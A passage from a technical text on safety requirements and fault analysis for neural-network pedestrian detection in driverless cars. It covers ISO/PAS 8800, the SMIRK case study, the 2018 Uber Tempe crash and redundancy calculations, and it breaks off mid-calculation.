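where M(i) is the system's output, A the assumptions about the input and G the guarantee. For the taxi, A might be "a person at least half visible within 40 metres" and G "the output contains a person within half a metre of that place". Since nobody can prove this for every input, Burton replaces it with a minimum probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do. That probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which he concedes nobody can fully describe.

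### Twenty-one frames

A minimum detection probability per camera image can be a badly misleading requirement, although it is the obvious one to write into the contract. Suppose the pedestrian first becomes visible when the taxi is 40 metres away. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the taxi needs 16 metres to stop, including the half-second delay, so it can travel 24 metres before it must have detected her. That takes 2.16 seconds, which gives the network about 21 chances to detect her at ten frames a second.

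If the network misses the pedestrian in each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the other frames, it misses her in all 21 frames with probability 10⁻²¹. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each meet 20 crossing pedestrians a night would have one such miss in about 10,000 times the age of the universe. On this reasoning, a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would be more than good enough.

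The frames aren't independent, though. Between one frame and the next the taxi moves about a metre, while the pedestrian wears the same coat under the same street lamp. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 looks, for whatever reason, like nothing the network has learned to recognise, and that it misses her in every frame. If q is the share of such people and p the chance of a miss per frame for everyone else, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all n frames is

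q + (1 − q)pⁿ = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻²¹ (very nearly).

The second term no longer matters. The fleet now misses two pedestrians every night, and the true floor stays at 10⁻⁴ no matter how many frames the camera takes.

Yet the average over single frames rises only from 10% to 10.009%, a change too small to notice in a test report. If the developers then cut p to 0.01, they can announce a tenfold improvement while the fleet still misses two people a night. Driving more slowly doesn't help much either. At 30 km/h the network gets 36 frames instead of 21, but the extra frames don't help a person it misses in every frame. The lower speed only makes the impact milder.

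Real misses probably lie between these two cases. A network may miss a pedestrian for a second as she passes in front of a bright shop window, then detect her again. The requirement should therefore limit the share of pedestrians whom the network has not reported by the time the taxi must brake, rather than the share of frames in which it misses someone.

### How rare a persistent miss must be

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose working down from the target for the whole system with a fault tree until each learned component has its own permitted failure probability. A rough version for the taxi starts from its budget of 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and gives half of that to unrecognised pedestrians. The taxi meets two crossing pedestrians an hour. Assume, as before, that half of them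 jump clear, and that one in ten of the others dies. Then

2 × q × 0.5 × 0.1 ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

so q can be at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, or one pedestrian in about 3.3 million. The floor of one in 10,000 is more than 300 times too high.

Dong and colleagues use the probability of misclassification per random input as their measure, with inputs drawn as they occur in operation. Because a car films people for seconds at a time, a whole encounter must count as one input, or the calculation goes wrong in the way just described.

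Averages over people can hide just as much as averages over frames. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the network persistently misses one wheelchair user in 200 and nobody else, the overall rate is again one in 10,000, but wheelchair users bear all of the risk. Burton accordingly says that a requirement can limit successive errors and call for errors to be distributed equally across classes of input. A fuller version of "detect pedestrians" for the taxi might read as follows, where every limit except the one just derived is invented.

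| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone on foot, in a wheelchair or on a scooter, whether upright, sitting or lying |
| Where | On the road or within 2 metres of it, up to 40 metres ahead, at least half visible |
| Single frames | No more than 10% missed |
| Persistent misses | No more than one pedestrian in 3.3 million still unreported when the taxi must brake |
| Groups | No more than twice that rate for children, wheelchair users, road workers or people in dark clothes |
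| Position | Within 0.5 metres |
| Confidence | About 80% of detections that carry a confidence of 0.8 are correct |

The fifth row covers only the groups that somebody thought to list. Testing it also takes a very large number of encounters for each group, because the required rate is so low. Even so, a developer who has to fill in that row will notice that the data contain almost no wheelchair users, which they would never learn from the row on single frames.

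### Which ISO 26262 methods suited machine learning in 2017

A developer can also control quality through the way people work, and ISO 26262 recommends methods for this based on a function's ASIL. Salay and colleagues checked which methods in the 2011 edition still made sense for a learned component. The software part listed 75 methods, 34 of them for single units of software.

About 40% of those unit-level methods did not apply to a trained network. One of them forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, which keeps programs readable, but a table of weights has no variable names. Some methods carried over unchanged, mostly because the tester doesn't need to know how the component works, as in testing with values at the edge of the permitted range. Engineers could also still inject faults by cutting links in the network or altering weights at random. A third group needed adapting,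 including walk-throughs, because a programmer can take colleagues through code line by line but not through millions of weights.

Most of the highly recommended methods that suited machine learning were for the lower ASILs, so developers of the riskiest functions got the least help. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should describe the purpose of each method, such as making the design clear to a reviewer, and let developers choose how to achieve it. They also wanted requirements for training sets. Wherever the ASIL was high, they wanted fault tolerance as well, because they thought more data alone was unlikely to bring the error rate low enough.

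Their counts are now of historical interest, since ISO issued a second edition of the standard in 2018.

### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its supplement for components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies to series-production road vehicles, and ISO notes that it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. In February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

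Developers first decide which parts of the car the new document governs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a network that estimates how much charge a battery holds, and leaves the conventional parts under ISO 26262. In the taxi, the new document would govern the pedestrian network, while the brake controller would stay under ISO 26262. The engineers then allocate safety requirements to the network. If it cannot achieve a rate of one persistent miss in 3.3 million, they return the problem to the designers of the whole car, who might add another sensor or lower the speed limit.

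Abbaspour and colleagues write that, under ISO/PAS 8800, a network's requirements should come from sources including the car's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, general properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Their example is a module that checks whether a car is still on roads where it may drive itself. For robustness, the module's loss of accuracy must not exceed 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. For fairness, differences between urban, suburban and rural roads must not exceed 2 percentage points. Based on a safety analysis, the module must calculate its confidence at least five times a second, and the car must begin a safe fallback within 100 milliseconds if that confidence drops below 0.80.

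For reliability, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. These limits are hard to reconcile. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it does so 180,000 times in ten hours. The first limit would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second allows one. The two agree only if "one false classification" can mean a single unbroken episode, in which case the module could be wrong for six minutes at a stretch, long enough to drive 10 kilometres at 100 km/h. The figures are offered as a proof of concept, but a real requirement would have to resolve this ambiguity, which is the same one as in the 21 frames.

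ISO/PAS 8800 treats data with the formality that older standards reserve for code. A data set has its own requirements, design, safety analysis, tests and maintenance. Developers must create two-way links between every safety requirement and the data requirements that support it. If the taxi's developers delete a batch of night-time images, the links show that the requirement on road workers has lost some support. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies completeness and independence as critical properties of the data. It also names speed as a main unsolved difficulty, because developers revise data sets faster than they can repeat a thorough safety evaluation. The life cycle continues after release, and its stages in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) include monitoring on the road and learning from real-world data.

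Werling and colleagues think the document starts too late, because developers who follow it need error rates for the learned component that have already been derived from the acceptable risk of the whole car. Existing standards give little help with that derivation for cars that drive without supervision. The calculation that gave one in 3.3 million supports their criticism, since it depended on several guesses, and a different guess about how many victims die would have changed the result in proportion. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, found that the car industry had not yet adopted the data-driven, iterative processes that were becoming common in general AI standards.

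### SMIRK, a published example

Car makers rarely publish the requirements for their networks. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released a complete set for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, along with the code, data and test results. SMIRK assists a human driver on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

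When the radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result before the car brakes. The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image of the object and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder has learned to do this only for images like the training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is something else, and the cage rejects the detection. The cage also applies a few written rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly.

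SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This leads to limits on missed pedestrians and on ghost braking, which is braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The table gives the main limits and the results on the verification data, 208,884 images that a separate team kept back for the final test.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
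|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in published guidance on machine-learning safety, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of deaths, and confirmed by trial that it worked for SMIRK.

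The last row of the table is meant to limit persistent misses. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the network must miss no pedestrian more than once. The team allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%, and recorded the result of 2.3% as a pass, although it fails the written requirement. Even the stricter limit would not be enough for the taxi, because a network could meet it while missing one pedestrian in 100 the whole time they were in view, if it recognised everyone else perfectly.

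The cage cut false detections by a factor of 14 and raised close-range misses by a factor of 18. It also follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian in a single frame, SMIRK ignores that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter. Borg and colleagues accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false detections because they judged that a driver can easily make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but can do nothing about ghost braking. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake after a miss, so its developers could not reuse that trade-off.

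### The road worker in SMIRK's data

SMIRK has 20 data requirements, grouped under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds up to 15 km/h, and the box that marks a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. A table links the data requirements to the safety requirements, much as ISO/PAS 8800 now requires. It links none of them to the limit on repeated misses, although a gap in the data is a likely cause of such misses.

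The simulator had eight human figures, and a script ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The developers trained SMIRK on three figures and reserved three others for verification, namely a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The 208,884 images therefore contain only three people.

With the cage on, SMIRK missed the road worker in 2,600 images and the woman in 87. Nearly all the images in which it missed the road worker showed him within 50 metres. He probably appeared at that range about as often as the child, because they went through the same scenarios. If so, SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of his close-range images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three pedestrians, 3.2%, is well below it. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK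 met all its requirements, and they singled out children for closer study.

The cage probably rejected the road worker because none of the three figures used for training was a road worker, so the autoencoder classed him as unfamiliar. The developers had deliberately used different figures for training and the final test to keep the test independent. With only eight figures, completeness and independence conflict, because each figure held back for the test is missing from the training data. A real data set has thousands of people, but the same conflict arises with rare groups.

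Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and it ignored the cubes, cones and other shapes in the remaining 13. It hit the pedestrian in two scenarios in which she started within 20 metres of the car. The road worker appeared in only four scenarios. If each of those had an 8.5% chance of revealing the problem, there would be a 70% chance that all four passed.

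Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. SMIRK does not cover people sitting or lying on the road. In the simulator, every pedestrian has the same radar signature and the roadside is empty unless someone scripts an object into it, so the network learned little about what is not a pedestrian. They leave open how to write data requirements for such negative examples, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

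### When one network does the driving

All of these requirements apply where one component in the car passes a list of objects to the next. An end-to-end network outputs driving commands or a trajectory directly and needs no such list. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging this design under ISO 26262, because the standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components. Engineers may be able to identify a part of the network that responds to pedestrians, but that part emerged during training and may have moved or disappeared after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues also cited theoretical work showing that, in some cases, an end-to-end network needs exponentially more training data than separate components do.

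Developers who favour the design usually argue that a list of objects discards information. The entry "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, standing still" omits that she is looking at her phone, or that a ball has just rolled past her. A network trained as a whole can use such cues even if nobody has named them. It also avoids gaps between the specifications of separate components, like the one in the earlier example of the woman hidden by a van. The most important requirement, that the car does not hit people, can also be stated without referring to lists of objects.

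That last argument has some force, but an end-to-end network is harder to test. Engineers can test a separate perception network on everyone the taxi passes on the pavement, by checking whether the network detected them. They can judge an end-to-end network only by how the car behaves, and the car usually doesn't need to react to a person on the pavement. If the taxi passes 1,000 people a night and 20 of them cross in front of it, the engineers get 20 tests instead of 1,000. Some of those 20 are ambiguous, because a taxi that stops at a red light while a woman crosses may not have detected her.

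Developers can recover some ability to measure missed detections in an end-to-end network by training it to output a list of objects as well. This doesn't guarantee that the driving part of the network uses the same information, so the list could include a pedestrian even when the trajectory runs through her. Developers can also limit the output, for instance by rejecting any trajectory that passes through an occupied pedestrian crossing. A separate component must then determine whether the crossing is occupied, and someone must again write a pedestrian-detection requirement for that component.

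The 2017 objection shows that end-to-end driving fits the standard badly, but not that it is more dangerous. Companies have since collected far more driving data, so the argument about the size of the training set may have weakened. The instability still creates extra work when developers modify an AI system, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to have it approved again before they return it to the road. If they retrain a separate pedestrian network, they can keep much of the evidence for the planner and concentrate on the new network and its effects on the rest of the car. If they retrain an end-to-end network to recognise road workers, its response to red lights may also have changed, so they have to test that again.

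## Tracing a failure back to its cause

When a self-driving car fails to stop for someone, engineers have to find out why before they can decide what to change. They work backwards from the failure to the error that caused it, then to the fault that caused the error. This works well for hardware and for rules that a programmer wrote. With a trained network, engineers can usually find the error but may disagree about the fault.

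### A stuck memory cell

Suppose the example taxi is driving at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. It should stop in 16 metres, but it hits her at about 23 km/h. The logs show that the planning software requested a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the brakes delivered only 2.8.

The brake controller stores each request as a whole number of tenths, so 6 m/s² becomes 60, or 00111100 in binary. The memory cell for the digit worth 32 has worn out and always reads 0. The controller therefore reads back 00011100, which is 28, and brakes at 2.8 m/s².

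The worn memory cell, stuck at 0, is the fault, and the stored 28 is the error. Requests of up to 3.1 m/s² have a 0 in that position anyway, so the fault can stay dormant through weeks of gentle driving until the first emergency stop activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates a fault its activation pattern, and they call a fault solid if an investigator can reproduce the activation. This fault is solid, because a technician can write 60 to the memory and read back 28. The technician then replaces the chip.

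As with the misaligned camera earlier, each failure is a fault for the next level up. The memory fails by returning the wrong number, the brake controller by braking too weakly, and the car by not stopping. An investigator could go further back and ask why nobody had tested the memory. How far back to go depends on what the people who commissioned the investigation can change.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

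On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit but had no crosswalk at that point. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

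| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
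| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
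| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no measurable movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. If we assume she walked at 1.4 m/s, she would have moved 3.6 metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever the software classified her as.

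Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase that deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software was designed to slow the car gradually, even though full braking would have softened the impact more.

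A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the one-second suppression of braking did much less harm than the wrong predictions before it. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under Uber's braking limits. When the software detected the emergency, only 22 metres remained. If the car had braked immediately under the same limits, it would still have reached the point of impact at over 30 mph (48 km/h). The calculation ignores the extra time a slower car would have given her to get clear.

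Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber disabled it during automated driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo gave NTSB investigators a simulation that assumed perfect sensors. In it, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

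The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car.

### One level's failure is the next level's fault

The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB found no relevant mechanical defect. The 2004 vocabulary still applies at every level.

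| Level | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Unclear | A woman on foot stored as a vehicle, bicycle or unknown object | Tracking receives a wrong class that keeps changing |
| Tracking | The changing class, and the rule that discards earlier positions | A record with no history | Prediction receives no sign that she is moving sideways |
| Prediction | The missing history, and the assumptions about how objects move | A path that does not cross the car's | The planner receives no warning of a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact |
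| Planning | The late warning, and the restrictions on emergency braking | A plan without hard braking | The brakes receive no command in time |
| Car with operator | The missing command, the disabled Volvo system and the distracted operator | A car heading for her with nobody braking | The collision |

Uber's engineers introduced several of the faults in the table on purpose, though not the one in the first row. Avižienis and colleagues call these deliberate, nonmalicious faults. They usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. Suppressing braking for a second reduced false alarms, and disabling the Volvo system avoided radar interference, but Uber relied on the operator to make up for both.

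The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. For an engineer, the table is more useful than a single probable cause, because correcting any of several failures it lists might have saved Herzberg.

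After the crash, Uber changed many of the items in these rows. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked at once in an emergency. In Uber's simulation, it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This supports the overall diagnosis, but the simulation tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them, if any, would have been enough alone.

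### What is the fault when a network misses someone?

The first row of the table is the hardest to complete because the NTSB gave two explanations. In one passage, it wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which points to an inadequate specification. In another, it wrote that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which points to a performance limit.

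Suppose the example taxi's network misses a person pushing a bicycle at night, even though its cameras and computer are working. Investigators might propose five different faults as the cause.

A single weight can be a fault. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) describes a damaged connection that leaves a weight "stuck at 0", much like the worn memory cell. The correct value in that case is the one that training produced. But if the computer has stored every weight as training left it, no document specifies what any of them should have been.

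A toy detector shows the difficulty. It reports a pedestrian if

0.6 × legs + 0.5 × upright shape − 0.4 × wheels

is at least 0.5. A person pushing a bicycle scores 0.7 for legs, 0.8 for upright shape and 1 for wheels, which gives 0.42, so the detector misses them. Changing 0.6 to 0.75 would fix this, and so would changing 0.4 to 0.3. Nothing in the arithmetic makes one of these weights more faulty than the other, and either change would also alter the detector's result for other images. Avižienis and colleagues allow an analyst to treat a component as indivisible if its internal structure can't be discerned or isn't of interest, and for this miss it makes sense to treat the whole set of weights that way.

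The 2004 definitions count omissions, meaning failures to do something that should have been done, as faults. Failing to collect night-time images of people pushing bicycles could be one. The investigators would have to show that this omission caused the network to miss the person, since networks often recognise things that were absent from their training data. They could train ten copies of the network with such images and ten without. If nine of the ten trained without them miss the person and only one of the ten trained with them does, the missing images are a convincing cause.

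**A labelling mistake** is the possible cause most like an ordinary programming mistake. If someone labelled a person as a bicycle, someone else can find the label and correct it. But one wrong label among a million probably changes little. If thousands of labels are wrong because the instructions said to label anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist, the fault is in the instructions rather than in the labellers' work.

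Developers can locate many faults in learned systems. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' forum. They then asked 21 other developers about the 15 resulting categories. For each of 13 categories, at least half the developers had experienced such a fault. But the items came from problems that somebody had noticed and discussed, so the study can't show how often a network fails to detect a person with no identifiable mistake behind the failure.

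Suppose detecting people with bicycles would prevent one miss in 10,000 images but cause three false detections of parked bicycles. If the training objective counts both kinds of mistake equally, training will favour the network that misses the person. If it counts a miss as heavily as 100 false detections, training will favour the network that detects the person. The first objective is a deliberate fault in the 2004 sense, although its designers may not have realised that they were deciding how much a missed pedestrian should count relative to a false detection.

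**The decision to let braking depend on the network alone** is a fault in the car's design if the developers knew that the network persistently misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The taxi's target allows only one in 3.3 million. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it wrote that Uber should have anticipated misclassifications and added other layers of protection. This answer holds whichever of the other four is right, but it doesn't help the people who train the network improve it.

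All five candidates can meet the 2004 definition of a fault, and several can be present at once. An investigator should prefer those that an experiment can test, so the examples, the labels and the objective are better candidates than individual weights.

Before looking for a cause, engineers also have to decide whether the network has failed. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a wrong output from an ordinary program indicates a bug, but a misclassification does not necessarily, since no network can guarantee complete accuracy. Under the 2004 definitions, a system can meet its specification and still fail. A pedestrian detector's function is to detect pedestrians, so missing one is a failure even if the network stays within its permitted error rate.

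Avižienis and colleagues call each departure from correct service a service failure. In their terms, a dependability failure occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every missed pedestrian is therefore a service failure. A network that misses one pedestrian in five million stays within the taxi's target, but missing one in 10,000 is a dependability failure as well.

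### What "functional insufficiency" adds

Engineers who use ISO 21448 can describe the miss without first choosing among the five candidate causes. In the standard's terms, the functional insufficiency is the network's poor detection of people pushing bicycles in low light, and the triggering condition is a dark street where someone is pushing a bicycle.

Burton fits these terms into the older chain. A triggering condition exposes an insufficiency in the model, and the model produces an erroneous output. The error can lead to an unsafe action unless later processing compensates for it, for instance by comparing the output with lidar data. The insufficiency thus resembles a dormant fault, and the triggering condition resembles the fault's activation pattern. Burton attributes the insufficiency itself to limits of the training data or of the network's design.

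The newer term, "insufficiency," lets engineers work with a weakness that they can measure but cannot trace to a cause. If the network detects 99.9% of pedestrians but only 90% of those pushing bicycles at night, engineers can slow the taxi on dark streets while others look for the cause. Uber's specification also had an insufficiency, because it omitted people crossing away from crosswalks.

Saying that the taxi missed a person with a bicycle because it had an insufficiency in detecting people with bicycles adds nothing to the crash report. The claim becomes useful when engineers test it on new images. If the network detects 900 of 1,000 new people pushing bicycles at night but 999 of 1,000 people walking without them, the insufficiency is real. If it detects both groups equally well, the bicycle was irrelevant and the investigators need another explanation.

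### Failure mode analysis for machine learning

Some engineers have adapted failure mode and effects analysis to find weaknesses before they cause a crash. They trace the effects of each failure, rank the failures by probability and severity, and act on the worst, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes. They can also apply this method to a neural network's outputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) ranks misread traffic signs, such as a 60 km/h limit read as 120.

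Engineers can apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the process that produces a neural network. In June 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, presented *The ML FMEA*. It divides the process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. For each step, it lists possible failures, causes and countermeasures. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of more.

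As in car manufacturing, the team rates severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. An invented row for the example taxi, set out vertically, might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | The network does not report people pushing bicycles at night |
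| Cause | The recording cars drove mostly by day |
| Effect on the car | The taxi brakes late or not at all |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Detection | 8, because the test images have the same gap |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 |
| Current control | A general instruction to record varied scenes |
| Recommended action | Record 5,000 such people at night, and reserve 1,000 of them for testing |
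| Owner | Head of data collection |

If the action lowers occurrence and detection to 3 each, the risk priority number falls to 90. The row records a specific task and who is responsible for it, so a later investigator can check whether that person did the work. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the template this way after a failure on the road.

The method is harder to apply to neural networks than to motors and chips because a network's failures depend on its input, whereas a seized lidar motor has much the same effect on any street. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that it is difficult to find a complete or even representative set of scenes for examining how failures affect a driverless vehicle. Listing the failures is also difficult. With 40 kinds of traffic sign, a network can mistake one for another in 40 × 39 = 1,560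 ways, even before accounting for dirt, glare or the angle of view.

The ratings can also mislead because the occurrence figure is partly a guess, as nobody knows how often the network will encounter an unnoticed gap. Multiplying the ratings also gives a fatal failure rated 10 × 2 × 5 the same priority as a minor one rated 4 × 5 × 5.

Finally, the analysis rarely leads to a part that someone can replace. The countermeasures that Schmitt and colleagues list are mostly general good practice, and some do not address the failure they are meant for. They pair late data with quality checks, which would not make the data arrive sooner, and a wrong choice of algorithm with automatic tuning of the training settings. They write that they have yet to demonstrate the method on a real project. For now, the method is better supported as a checklist for developers than as a way to predict how a network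 will fail.

### What the failure records show

Records from the road can show which causes occur in practice. An early source was the reports California required from companies on disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed these reports in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). In data covering 144 cars and 1,116,605 miles from September 2014 to November 2016, they attributed 64% of the 5,328 disengagements to learned perception and decision systems.

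They obtained this figure by matching phrases in the companies' short log entries. They classified "software module froze" as a problem with the computing system and "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a problem with machine learning. They also assigned "recklessly behaving road user" to machine learning and design, although the company that wrote the entry was blaming the road user. The labels are therefore judgements about the fault, often based on a single line of text.

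The 64% is also weak evidence about Waymo, which drove 95% of the miles but had only 9% of the disengagements. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz together drove less than 0.4% of the miles but had nearly two thirds of the disengagements. The result mainly reflects early prototypes that needed a driver's help every mile or two, and is not a current failure rate for robotaxis.

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so newer evidence has to come from other records, such as Waymo's 2026 recalls. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in its June recall had the defect, because it was in their shared software, whereas a worn memory cell affects only one car. In San Antonio, the software detected the floodwater but responded wrongly. It lost the police officer's command at the junction when traffic hid him, much as Uber's software had lost Herzberg's earlier positions. For the closed freeway lanes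 in the Bay Area, Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

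## Using redundancy and monitors to tolerate faults

Developers can't find every fault before a driverless car goes into service, so they also try to keep the remaining faults from causing failures. They can have several components do the same job and compare the results, or add a monitor that checks one component's output. Both methods work well when a part breaks, but less well when a neural network has never learned to recognise a particular pedestrian.

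### Copies, votes and different designs

The simplest form of redundancy is duplication, in which two identical computers do the same calculation and a separate device compares the results. In the earlier example, a worn memory cell changed a braking request from 6 m/s² to 2.8 m/s². A second computer would still read 6 m/s², and the disagreement would reveal a fault, though not which computer had it. With three computers, the car can take a majority vote and brake at 6 m/s².

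Suppose each computer fails at random once in 10,000 hours. Over a ten-hour shift, each fails with probability p = 0.001. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail, with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 0.000003,

or about 330 times less often than a single computer. This benefit lasts only if someone repairs failed computers. Without repairs, the trio becomes less reliable than one computer after about 6,900 hours, because by then each has more likely failed than not. The layout matters too. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) compares ways of combining three sensors with three computers, and the least reliable layouts are those that need all three computers.

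Running identical copies of a neural network does not protect against mistakes it learned in training. Three copies of a network that detects pedestrians have the same weights, so if one misses a woman in an image, all three miss her, and voting does not catch the error. Engineers therefore use diversity, which means building channels (paths from a sensor to a list of objects) that differ in their design, training data or sensors. The table shows which faults each arrangement can mask if every channel runs on its own computer.

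| Fault | Three copies of one network | Different networks, same camera | Separate camera and lidar channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer stops working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network has not learned to recognise a certain kind of coat | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Low sun blinds the camera | No | No | Yes |
| The labellers left out people on scooters | No | No, if the networks share the labels | No, if the channels share the labels |
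| A van hides the pedestrian | No | No | No |

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, rather than by the number of sensors. Lidar can back up a camera for locating pedestrians, but not for reading the colour of a traffic light. Separate sensors may also depend on the same software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that radar still measures distance when sunlight blinds a camera, but that frozen or delayed frames can corrupt the data before the car combines the sensors' data.

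Engineers must also choose how many channels have to agree. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists the common rules, such as accepting an object if any channel reports it or only if a set number do. Suppose three independent channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and report a non-existent pedestrian in one empty scene in 1,000. If one report is enough, the system misses one pedestrian in a billion but reports a non-existent one in about three empty scenes in 1,000. If two channels must agree, both error rates are about three in a million.

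| The car brakes if a pedestrian is reported by | Missed pedestrians | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 1 in a billion | 1 in 333 |
| At least two channels | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| All three channels | 1 in 333 | 1 in a billion |

### The effect of a shared cause

These figures depend on the channels failing independently. Take a camera channel and a lidar channel that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 for a whole encounter, in a taxi that brakes if either detects her. If the misses are independent, both channels miss her once in a million encounters. If 10% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain, the probability becomes

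0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008,

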